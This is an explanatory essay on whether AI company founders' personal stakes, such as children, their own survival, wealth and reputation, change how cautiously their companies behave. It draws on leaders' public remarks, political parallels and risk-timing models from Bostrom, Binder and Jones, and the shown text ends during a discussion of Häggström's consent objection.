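# Does a founder's personal stake in the long-term future change how AI companies behave?

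## What a personal stake is, and what AI company leaders have said about theirs

A personal stake is anything that makes the future matter to a leader apart from the duties of the job, such as relatives, an aging body, money to gain or lose, or a reputation that may outlive them. The small group of people who run the companies building the most capable AI systems all have such stakes, and several of them have said publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction. Some observers expect personal stakes to make a leader more careful with a dangerous technology. Others expect them to make the leader hurry or want control, and still others doubt that one person's feelings matter much compared with competitors, investors and the law.

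Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had his first child in February 2025. That June, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether fatherhood had changed how he saw the building of advanced AI. He replied that many people had told him they were glad he was having a child because they thought he would make better decisions for humanity. *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now* (Smith, 2025) also quotes him as saying, "I really wanted to get it right before," and reports that he said he still did.

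Altman's reply only partly supports the theory. He passed it on without disputing it, and in the same interview he said that fatherhood had "totally rewired all of my priorities", starting with a change he noticed within the first hour. But if he already wanted to get it right, having a child would have changed little on that point. He had been blunter two months earlier, on stage with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, he said he had cared about not destroying the world before his son was born, and "I didn't need a kid for that part." He said fatherhood had made time away from his son a bigger sacrifice and made him think more about the future his son would live in. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Laurie Segall that people often asked whether he now felt more responsible. He said, in remarks reported in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam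 Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her*, that his "highest order bit" was to avoid destroying the world with AI.

That account stayed the same for a year, which is some evidence for it. But almost any chief executive would give it, since saying that a baby had made him more careful would mean admitting he had been less careful before.

Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that Altman still held his post in December 2026, when he spoke at an Amazon conference. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, a part of Google, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai. Elon Musk leads xAI and Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta. All of them except Pichai helped to found the companies they run. Being a founder matters most where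 it brings founder control. This is the legal power to decide against the wishes of others through votes, shares or board seats.

In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). In February 2025, Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20 per cent. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

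### Four kinds of stake

A leader's personal stake usually means their children and other relatives. Having this stake is supposed to make the leader give more weight to harms that would affect their own family as well as strangers. Children may also lengthen a parent's time horizon, which is how far into the future they consider the consequences of their decisions.

Discount rates can illustrate how large that second effect could be. A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a person gives less weight to later benefits and harms. At 5 per cent a year, a harm fifty years away counts for about 9 per cent of the same harm today. At 1 per cent, it counts for about 61 per cent. If having a child moved a parent from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, that parent would give about seven times as much weight to benefits and harms fifty years away. But some of these leaders expect the decisive period much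 sooner. Musk said in February 2025 that AI would be smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030. A harm five years away counts for 78 per cent at the higher rate and 95 per cent at the lower one, so a lower rate changes little when the danger is that close. It would matter more for slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human influence over several decades.

Economists sometimes go further and assume dynastic altruism. Parents care about their child's welfare, which depends partly on the grandchildren's welfare, and so on through later generations. Under that assumption, having even one child gives a leader a stake in the whole human future, though real parents may not care much about descendants beyond their grandchildren.

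Leaders have a separate stake in their own survival, whether or not they have children, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a critical book on OpenAI, argues in The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025) that the rich can accept damage to the world because they have "the wealth to build the bunkers". Her example is climate change, where the point has some force. A bunker would be much less use if people were attacked by a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Concern for their own survival can also lead leaders to favour faster development. A leader who expects AI to cure diseases may see each year of delay as another year in which they could die before the cures arrive.

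Wealth and control often go together, but Altman runs OpenAI without owning a stake in it, according to Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026), a summary of a discussion of his Forbes profile. His later interview on the podcast Invest Like The Best had a segment on the reasons. HotNews.ro's *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman* gives Forbes's estimate of his fortune as $3.1 billion, and OpenAI's value in November 2026 as $1.25 trillion. A financial stake in the company therefore explains little of what he does. A desire for power is harder to rule out, and he has raised the subject himself. In April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house, he wrote that AI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things. In the passage that PC Gamer quotes, he added that OpenAI wants a voice but "not to have all the power". Control can also be a family matter,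 as in Musk's reported remark about passing control to his children.

The last kind of stake is reputation after death, which Altman says he doesn't value. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine* (Munis, 2026) draws on an interview in which he said the dead get "zero value" from being remembered. He would rather have been useful. Yet he used to write letters about his work for his son to read when he was older. He stopped on his lawyers' advice, because opponents in a lawsuit could have demanded the letters as evidence. Wanting his son to understand his choices is a much narrower wish than wanting fame, and it could be classed under children as easily as under reputation. The four kinds of stake are useful for sorting evidence, but a real motive may belong to several at once.

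### From a private wish to a company's conduct

"Behaviour" also needs to be divided into parts, because a stake could change one part of what a company does without changing the rest. One part is risk-taking, which covers how fast a company trains stronger models, how long it tests them and whether it ever holds one back. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI must be willing to hold a model back.

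Governance choices determine who can overrule a company's leader. OpenAI's board formally had that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. The board said it lacked confidence in his leadership and raised concerns that included the company's safety processes. Employees and investors protested, and he returned in less than a week.

Companies also make commitments about humanity's long-run future. For example, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI declared in an essay that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

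Worry about their children's future might lead a founder to test models for longer and also to refuse to share control. An observer would call that founder careful based on the testing alone, but might say the opposite based only on the governance.

Another difficulty is that a leader without children can be committed to the long-run future for purely philosophical reasons. Longtermism, for example, is the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. It fits most easily with an impersonal view, on which possible future people count too, including those whose existence depends on the choice being made. Love for a particular child is closer to a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. So a leader could become a devoted parent and care no more than before about people living in the year 3000.

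A leader's personal stake affects what the company does only if it changes what the leader wants, those wants change the leader's decisions, and those decisions change the company's conduct. If each step passed on half of a change, only an eighth of the original change would reach the company's conduct.

Altman's remarks are mostly relevant to what he wants. He describes large changes in how he spends his time but no change in his wish to avoid catastrophe. That wish may already have been as strong as it could be. Or he may be a poor judge of how he has changed, in which case his friends' theory could still be right.

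A founder's decisions depend on what he believes about the risk as well as on what he wants. Anderson asked Altman to imagine a button that would very likely give his son an unbelievable life, but with a 10 per cent chance of destroying him. Altman said he would not press it, and that he did not feel he was doing anything like that in his work. The difference was how dangerous he thought the work was, not how much he loved his son. A parent who thinks the danger is low enough can continue at full speed with a clear conscience. But a high estimate doesn't necessarily stop a founder either, since Musk puts the risk at 20 per cent, twice that of Anderson's button, and also builds AI.

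One reason is that a leader may think slowing down is also dangerous. Pillay reports that Dario Amodei has said almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife", because humanity could lose control if companies build too fast, and authoritarian countries could win if they build too slowly. A parent who accepts this has reasons both to hurry and to delay, and loving their child more strengthens both.

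The last link depends on managerial discretion, or how much choice competition, investors, law and the board leave a chief executive. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Pillay that idealism in public statements often doesn't match the "hard-nosed business logic" behind decisions, and that AI teams have had to skip steps to launch before a competitor. If that is typical, a chief executive's change of heart may not affect what the company releases. Researchers who study ordinary companies try to measure the CEO effect, the share of the differences between companies that they can attribute to who runs them.

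### Asked whether to have a child now

The fullest set of public answers comes from *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher and his wife learned they were having a baby around the time he began work on the film, and he asked his interviewees whether they would have a child today, given the state of AI.

Daniela Amodei called it "a great time to have a kid" and said she would probably have another, according to Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*, which took the wording from Business Insider. Altman found the prospect of becoming a parent exciting and overwhelming, and was staying up at night reading books on how to raise a child. He was not worried about children growing up alongside AI, though he expected they would never be smarter than AI in raw IQ. Hassabis thought having children was a wonderful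 idea, according to Lee's retelling of the Business Insider article for the Korean outlet DigitalToday.

Only Dario Amodei held back, saying there was too much uncertainty, so people should do what they were going to do anyway. He knew this answer was unsatisfying but had no other. Lee presents this as a reason to hesitate, but it could equally be a reason to leave AI out of the decision, since nobody knows which way AI should influence it. According to *Movie Review*, by the blogger thezvi, Musk agreed to take part in the film but was then too busy, and Zuckerberg declined.

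These answers are weak evidence of what anyone really expects. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *'I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?'* that the chief executives spend most of their screen time on talking points, and Roher himself said that Altman was not going to be "derailed by saying something stupid". It would also be hard to tell an expectant father that he had made a mistake. Altman was starting a family himself, so he had largely settled the question already. The answers do show that none of the four was willing to advise on camera against having children.

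### Expecting catastrophe and forgoing children

By contrast, when an interviewer at The Irish Times asked Hao why technology bosses seemed so unconcerned, and whether they did not care about their children's future, she replied that "many of them choose not to have children" because they do not think the world will last much longer. The newspaper's headline used a version of the remark with the bosses as its subject.

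Hao offers no names or numbers in the interview and does not say how she knows. It is also unclear whom she means by "them", because her next sentence is about people in "more extreme parts of the community" who would welcome a superior intelligence replacing humanity. She has reported on OpenAI since 2019 and may well have had particular people in mind, but nobody can check the claim as she stated it.

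The people who have publicly taken roughly the position Hao describes do not run the leading companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI will kill everyone, advises against having more children, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the documentary. *'Hold off from having kids because of AI'* (Das, 2023) describes a podcast interview in which Mo Gawdat, formerly chief business officer of Google's research arm X, told people without children to wait. The public record on current leaders mostly counts against Hao's claim. Altman now has two children. Musk told a rally in October 2024 that anyone thinking of a family should "start immediately", according to Fortune (2024), and four months later he gave his 20 per cent estimate of annihilation. A few counterexamples cannot refute a claim about "many", but they show that a leader can fear annihilation and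 still recommend having children.

Even a weak version of Hao's claim would make it hard to learn from comparing parents with non-parents. By thezvi's account of the documentary, many of those who expect AI to kill everyone say no to having a child now, while nearly all the optimists say yes. Beliefs about the future may affect who becomes a parent, as well as being affected by parenthood.

Comparing executives who have children with those who don't can mislead if people who expect catastrophe are less likely to become parents. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI executives, 50 expect catastrophe. Ten of those 50 have children, as do 40 of the other 50. Even if parenthood changed nobody's mind, only 10 of the 50 parents would be worried, compared with 40 of the 50 executives without children. An observer could wrongly conclude that having children makes executives complacent. This difference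 in who has children could also hide a real effect, if parenthood made people more careful but those who chose it were the least worried to begin with.

After the pessimists frightened him, Roher looked for people who could make him an optimist, and thezvi describes that part of the film as a search for relief, regardless of the truth. A new parent has a strong motive to believe that things will turn out well. If leaders respond as Roher did, having a child could make them value a safe future more but also lower their estimate of the danger, and the two effects on their decisions might cancel out.

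A natural experiment can avoid the sorting problem by using chance events, such as the sex of a child, in place of random assignment. But the leading AI companies have far too few founders for such a study. In Altman's case, one can at least compare OpenAI's decisions before and after February 2025, but its models, its rivals and the money at stake also changed after that date.

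## The case that having children makes a leader more careful

The people who told Altman that a child would improve his decisions were relying on an old argument, which starts from the claim that people take too much risk when others would bear most of the harm. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn a company $50 million, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so releasing early is bad for the world on balance. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $20 million, and releasing early looks profitable.

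Having children is supposed to make a leader more careful because harm that would otherwise fall only on others could also fall on the leader's family. This applies especially to harm that comes decades later, since children usually outlive their parents. On this view, a parent has more to lose from a dangerous decision than the same person would without children, and so accepts less risk.

Having children gives a founder much more reason to be careful about harms that would reach nearly everyone, such as a major war or the end of democracy, than about harms that would reach few people. If a model helps criminals defraud one person in a thousand, a founder with two children faces roughly a 1 in 500 chance that either child will be a victim, which is hardly a reason to delay a release.

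Even then, having children makes a leader more careful only if the leader can't shield them from the harm. When Segall asked Altman when he would let his son use AI, he answered "Not for a while", and Fox News reports that he hoped Segall wasn't letting her own son use it yet. A parent can protect one child this way without changing the product.

Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, described the last step of the argument about four centuries ago. In *Essay 8, Of Marriage and Single Life*, he wrote that a man with a wife and children "hath given hostages to fortune" and that families are "impediments to great enterprises, either of virtue or mischief". Bacon expected family men to hold back from good projects as well as bad ones. An AI founder who became cautious in that way might release fewer dangerous systems and fewer useful ones.

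### Musk and Bengio on children and the future

Musk has made a very broad version of this argument, writing in 2023 that "the childless have little stake in the future". When another user suggested that democracy would probably not last unless only parents could vote, he replied "Yup", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk appears to support limiting right to vote to parents*.

In February 2026 Musk applied the idea to AI. After the Wall Street Journal interviewed Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who helps shape the character of its Claude models, he responded that people without children "lack a stake in the future". According to indy100's *Elon Musk’s latest comments on parenting get exactly the response*, Askell answered that this depended on whether someone cares about "people in general" or mainly about their own relatives. She said she intended to have children but already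 felt a strong personal stake, because she cared about people thriving, related to her or not. She also granted that caring about one's children can make a person feel invested in the future "in a new and very profound way". Inquisitr's *Elon Musk Attacks AI Philosopher Over Parenting Comparison, Sparks Backlash* reports that Musk told her she could not understand his point until she had a child.

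The argument that having children makes a leader more careful requires only what Askell conceded, that a child can add to a stake someone already has. Musk made the much stronger claim that people without children have no stake, which a single childless person who cares about strangers would refute. Musk also called the philosopher William MacAskill a hypocrite for worrying about birth rates while having no child, and said hypocrites should not write a moral constitution for Grok, xAI's chatbot. MacAskill is best known for defending longtermism, so Musk's test would exclude someone who has spent much of his career arguing for the interests of future people.

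Musk has many children, so his own remarks about AI are awkward for his theory. He has said he would want to be there to see advanced AI even if it proved bad for humanity, although he thought it would most likely be good (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* reports that a year later he told The Economist that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't" and that people could be sad about the acceleration of AI or "join the club". These remarks don't refute the argument, because he might have been even more reckless without children. But they show that a father can believe children give him a stake in the future and still join a race he considers dangerous.

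Yoshua Bengio is a more persuasive example, though he has never run a leading AI company. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he was trying out ChatGPT in January 2023 while his one-year-old grandson played with toys. He thought about the boy at 21: "Will he have a life? Will he live in a democracy?" Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) report in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* that he felt he could not continue his usual research. He now works on what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to have no aim except giving truthful answers.

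Bengio had other reasons besides his grandson for changing his work. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He understood the danger intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Since he had a grandson by 2023, he must already have been a father in 2019, so being a parent had not been enough to change his work.

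In between, Bengio's grandson was born, but the evidence also changed. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 impressed Bengio so much that he revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He had thought it was decades to centuries away, and now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. This meant that the danger, which his grandson might never have faced on the old estimate, could come before the boy grew up. The grandchild probably made the new estimate harder to ignore, but he would have had much less effect on Bengio's work if Bengio had still thought the danger was a century away.

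Bengio also wrote that he felt empathy both for his grandson and for "the multitudes" whose lives AI might damage or destroy. That is close to Askell's position. A professor can also change his research without persuading investors or worrying about a rival's next product, so Bengio's case is weak evidence of what a chief executive could do after a similar change of mind.

### When the founder would die too

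The argument is weakest when the risk is extinction, because a founder without children would die too and so already has everything to lose.

Children can still make the loss larger. A 40-year-old founder who expects to live another 40 years, and counts only those years, would lose 40 years in a catastrophe. If the founder also has two small children with 80 years ahead of each, and values all those years equally, the loss rises to 200 years. That fivefold increase is too high for most people, because someone without children usually loves a partner, siblings or friends. If those people have 100 years left between them and the founder values those years equally too, the children raise the loss from 140 years to 300, about double.

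Whether a larger loss makes the founder accept less risk depends on what they hope to gain. A founder who weighs only expected gains and losses will accept a probability of catastrophe up to gain / (gain + loss). The table uses the simpler founder, who counts only their own life and the lives of any children. In one column, the gain is fame that the founder values as much as 4 more years of life. In the other, it is medicine that extends everyone's remaining life by a quarter.

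| Founder | Years lost in a catastrophe | Highest acceptable risk for fame | Highest acceptable risk for longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No children | 40 | 9% | 20% |
| Two children | 200 | 2% | 20% |

Having children makes a founder much more careful if only the founder would gain from success, but it makes no difference if the children would gain from success in the same proportion as they would lose from failure. A founder who sincerely believes that AI will cure diseases is closer to the second case, and could even hurry for fear of losing a relative to one of those diseases.

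But the table is based on the assumption that parents would gamble with a child's life as readily as with their own, and many would not. Altman, for example, refused to press Anderson's imaginary button. If parents demand much better odds for their children than for themselves, having children lowers the risk they will accept in both columns. This is probably the best reason to expect a parent to be more careful about extinction, but it applies only if the parent sees building AI as a gamble with the child's life, and Altman said he did not see it that way.

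The argument is stronger for harms that arrive after the founder's death. The 40-year-old in the example won't be alive to experience a harm that begins in 50 years, but the two children will be in their fifties. For someone who cares only about themselves and their family, having children turns a harm that wouldn't matter to them into one that matters a lot. For example, AI systems might gradually take over so many decisions that people could no longer take them back. Bengio's question about whether his grandson would live in a democracy is partly about this kind of harm.

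Altman's account of fatherhood fits this pattern. He told Segall that his feelings about "algorithmic feeds and iPads in small children's hands" had "changed hugely". He had watched children slightly older than his son refuse to give up the iPad. He said fatherhood had not changed his wish to avoid catastrophe, but had made this slower harm vivid. This is one man's description of his feelings, and it doesn't show that OpenAI did anything differently.

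Rich parents can also protect their children from some slow harms. They can choose a school with few screens or leave enough money that a child never needs a job. It would be much harder to buy protection from a dictatorship. Some slow harms might not arrive for centuries, after everyone the founder ever met has died.

### The same argument in politics

Politicians made this argument long before AI companies existed. In the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides, the Athenian leader Pericles speaks to parents who have lost sons in battle. He urges those who still can to have more children. He says nobody can expect fair policy from a citizen who does not bring "the interests and apprehensions of a father" to a decision. A father's stake in the decision was unusually direct in Athens, where voting for a campaign might mean sending his own son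 to fight. Modern researchers have looked for the same effect among American legislators with sons of draft age.

In July 2016, Andrea Leadsom was competing with Theresa May to become British prime minister. She told The Times that being a mother gave her "a very real stake in the future of our country, a tangible stake". She also said that May would be sad not to have children and that she did not want the contest to be about that. In her next answer, also included in ITV's *Transcript of Andrea Leadsom's interview with The Times* (2016), she said a parent could not dismiss a downturn because things would be fine in ten years, since her children would be starting their lives in that decade. She had a stake in "the next year, the next two". Her children gave her a reason to care more about the near future, whereas the argument about AI leaders is that children lengthen a parent's time horizon.

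Ruth Davidson, a fellow Conservative, replied that she had no children but had nieces and nephews and, "like everyone else", a very real stake in the country (The Independent, *Andrea Leadsom ‘disgusted’ over Times article on Theresa May and motherhood*). Leadsom accused The Times of misrepresenting her. She later said she had told May she was sorry for any hurt (Goodenough, *Andrea Leadsom gives an apology of sorts. But is it too late?*).

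J. D. Vance, who later became US vice-president, made a harsher version of the argument in a 2021 speech while running for the Senate. Weigel (2024) recounts in *What JD Vance told me about his 'childless cat ladies' attack line* that Vance asked why the country's leaders should be people without "a personal and direct stake in it via their own offspring". CBS News quotes him saying much the same on Fox News that year. Vance said in the speech that he did not mean people who wanted children but could not have them. Yet his examples included Kamala Harris, a stepmother of two, and Pete Buttigieg, who was adopting twins. If love for a child creates the stake, a step-parent or adoptive parent can have it too.

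When Weigel asked him about the idea in 2022, Vance gave a different reason for preferring parents. He said that people who spend time with children realise which policies harm them, and his main example was mask mandates in schools. This argument is about what parents know, and it could be true even if they cared no more than anyone else about the future. Altman's worry about iPads may also rest partly on this kind of knowledge, since it came from watching other people's children.

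The historian Niall Ferguson applied the argument to the economist John Maynard Keynes. At an investment conference in California in May 2013, he suggested that Keynes's philosophy reflected his being gay and therefore childless, the Associated Press (2013) reported. Two days later, Ferguson (2013), in *An Unqualified Apology*, called the remark "doubly stupid". He wrote that people without children obviously care about future generations too, and that he had forgotten that Keynes's wife had miscarried.

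Skidelsky (2013) writes in *Niall Ferguson was wrong about Keynes* that Keynes gave less weight to the distant future because it was uncertain. Keynes thought people could rarely know enough about distant consequences to justify sacrificing a present benefit for them. He also warned against sacrificing large numbers of living people for an uncertain goal, however attractive. A short time horizon therefore does not always make a person reckless, since someone who applied Keynes's rule to AI might refuse to risk the lives of people today for the sake of abundance later.

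### What exceptions prove

The usual reply to Leadsom, Vance and Musk is that people without children have often worked for posterity. Bacon thought they did so even more than parents. He wrote in *Of Parents and Children* that the noblest works came from childless men, who wanted to leave an image of their minds because they had been unable to leave one of their bodies. "So the care of posterity is most in them, that have no posterity." In his essay on marriage he added that such men had also given their money to the public, though he thought parents had good reason to take the "greatest care of future times". If he was right about the childless, a founder without children might care more about what the company leaves behind. That could make the founder careful with the company, or unwilling to let anyone slow it down.

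Bacon's examples can't show whether parents are more careful on average. Not all childless people care about future generations, as even a critic of Ferguson granted in Dorf on Law's *Economists Under Suspicion* (2013), and some parents neglect their children. A relative of Keynes argued in Standpoint's *Ferguson's Fact of Nature* (2013) that Ferguson's remark contained a central truth that he did not need to apologise for. Parents could be more careful on average even if Ferguson was completely wrong about Keynes.

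But a modest difference in averages is a poor guide to how one person will behave. Suppose that parents are more careful than non-parents by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. If caution follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen parent would be more careful than a randomly chosen non-parent about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were the same. A difference of that size could matter across thousands of executives, but only a handful of people run the leading AI companies.

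## The case that fear of death and illness makes a leader hurry

A parent who wants a child to reach old age has a reason to slow down a dangerous technology. But if the parent expects that technology to cure cancer or reverse ageing, they also have a reason to speed it up, because someone in the family could die waiting for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for warning about existential risk, has tried to work out how much danger this second reason could justify.

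In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas people who want to stop it often compare it to Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease soon will. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in roughly this position, since 170,000 people die every day and most of the others have only a few decades left.

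### How much risk a longer life could justify

Suppose a person expects to live L0 more years without superintelligence, and L1 more years if it arrives safely. If launching it now would kill everyone with probability x, the person's life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × L1. Launching raises life expectancy whenever that is more than L0, which means whenever

x < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom uses 40 years for L0, roughly the world average. For L1 he uses 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if medicine kept their yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. These values give a limit of 97 per cent. The table applies the same rule to a child, to a very old person, and to a more modest success that adds 20 years to each life.

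| Person | Years left without AI | Limit if success means 1,400 years | Limit if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 80 | 94% | 20% |
| Adult | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| Very old person | 5 | 99.6% | 80% |

The child has twice as much to lose as the adult. That difference hardly matters if both could gain more than a thousand years, but it matters much more if they could gain only 20. A founder who expects AI to bring ordinary medical progress should therefore be more careful on a child's behalf, while one who expects it to end ageing has almost no extra reason to be.

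Life after success might be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the adult's limit in the modest case would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

In this model, people accept more risk when they give more weight to future years. Without discounting, the highest risk the adult would accept is 97 per cent. If the adult discounts future years at 5 per cent a year, 40 years count for about 13 and 1,400 years for only about 20, so the limit falls to 32 per cent. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, they count for 29 and 93, and the limit is 69 per cent. A parent who hoped to live for centuries, and whose discount rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent after having a child, would therefore accept about twice as much risk as before. This contradicts the usual argument that having a child makes a parent more patient and therefore more careful.

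These limits come from the simplest version of the model, in which the only choice is between launching today and never launching. That version also counts 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. When he lets extra years count for less as a life gets longer, the best launch date in the model moves somewhat later, but usually not by much.

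### When waiting makes AI safer

A leader may be able to launch later instead of choosing between now and never. In 2021, Damon Binder published a simple model of this timing decision that compares the danger of launching with the dangers people face while they wait. Bostrom cites it as earlier work on the question.

Suppose the risk at launch is r, and safety work reduces it by a fraction λ each year. Waiting one more year then lowers the risk by about λ × r. But a person also has a mortality hazard, m, which is their chance of dying in a given year. Someone who dies while waiting loses the 1 − r chance of a good outcome, so the year costs them about m × (1 − r). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and the two become equal when

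r = m / (m + λ).

The next table assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The first row uses Binder's example of a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. The other rows are invented and do not describe any real founder's family. The last column shows how long each decider would wait if the risk started at 10 per cent.

| Whose survival counts | Average yearly hazard | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 10% |
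|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 1% | 23 years |
| Founder only (0.3%) | 0.3% | 2.9% | 12 years |
| Founder and child (0.02%), equally | 0.16% | 1.6% | 19 years |
| Founder, child and gravely ill parent (20%), equally | 6.8% | 40% | None |

A founder who cares only about their own survival would launch at almost three times the risk that is best for humanity's survival. Caring equally about a child removes most of that difference. But adding the ill parent raises the acceptable risk to 40 per cent, because the parent's chance of dying soon is so high that it dominates the average. In this model, which relatives a founder cares about matters much more than whether the founder has children.

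The rule for several people compares launching now only with waiting slightly longer, so it can miss a better date much further away. For the three people in the last row, the rule favours an immediate launch at a risk of 39 per cent. An average of 1.83 of them would then be alive to benefit. If their death rates stayed constant, waiting 30 years would raise that average to 1.87, although the parent would almost certainly be dead by then.

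The last row also assumes that a cure arrives as soon as the AI does. If the cure took five years to develop and test, the ill parent would have about a 37 per cent chance of living to receive it, and the acceptable risk would fall from 40 to about 25 per cent.

Bostrom's own timing model gives nearly the same formula, but he assumes that the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. With safety work at the same pace, it would be best to launch when the risk fell to about 19 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that would mean waiting a little over nine years.

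The 2.5 per cent figure overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly, so that people have 40 years left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day among about eight billion people is only about 0.8 per cent a year, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the acceptable risk is about 7 per cent. The acceptable risk would rise as the people alive today aged, but for now a healthy founder in their forties has little to lose from a delay of a year or two.

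### Relatives who cannot wait

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, so on purely selfish grounds they should prefer an earlier launch. He rejects the idea that a person has had enough life by about 70. In one study he cites, doctors asked hospital patients over 80 how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

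Concern for relatives complicates this. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's sake. Bostrom thinks these two effects might be "roughly a wash".

That may be true of a whole population, but not necessarily of one middle-aged leader. Suppose the founder in the table cares equally about the child and about an 80-year-old parent with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year. The acceptable risk is then about 15 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the founder alone. But the parent might not want to gamble with the grandchild's life, and a founder who gave more weight to the parent's wishes than to the parent's lifespan could end up waiting longer.

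A leader who feared death could hurry to develop superintelligence and still delay its release. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a company has built such a system, because researchers can then test it directly. He advises companies to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He thinks company leaders may have more control over that pause than over how soon the system becomes possible.

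### Why longer life changes the sums

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones reaches a similar result in a different way. He asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for becoming richer.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones estimates that the ratio in America is now about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000 a person. The ratio rises as people get richer, so eventually the extra growth no longer justifies the risk.

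How soon people would stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, they would use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, at a rate Jones considers more realistic, they would stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not start at all under either assumption.

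His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, followed by fast growth. On the more cautious assumptions about money, society should accept a risk of no more than 4.9 or 1.9 per cent, depending on how cautious people are. Even infinite wealth would raise those limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the limits under fast growth rise to 29 and 26.5 per cent. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones calls the size of this increase surprising. He attributes it to the fact that extra wealth matters less as people get richer, whereas a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

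This matters for AI leaders because most of them are already rich. Jones notes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to risk their lives for more consumption. He designed his model for whole societies, but if we stretch it to cover one person who consumes 100 times as much as the average American, that person should accept at most about a 0.07 per cent risk of death in exchange for infinite wealth. If AI would also halve their chance of dying each year, the limit rises to 25 per cent. In the model, a longer life is therefore almost the only benefit that would justify a billionaire taking such a risk.

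Patience again has opposite effects, making a leader careful or reckless depending on whether the leader expects AI to help people live longer. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk of catastrophe in exchange for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because a catastrophe would destroy more that people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent.

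### Objections to the surgery comparison

One of the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström's complaints is that a patient can consent to an operation, but nobody has asked the people whom superintelligence might kill. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that companies should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. He finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all.

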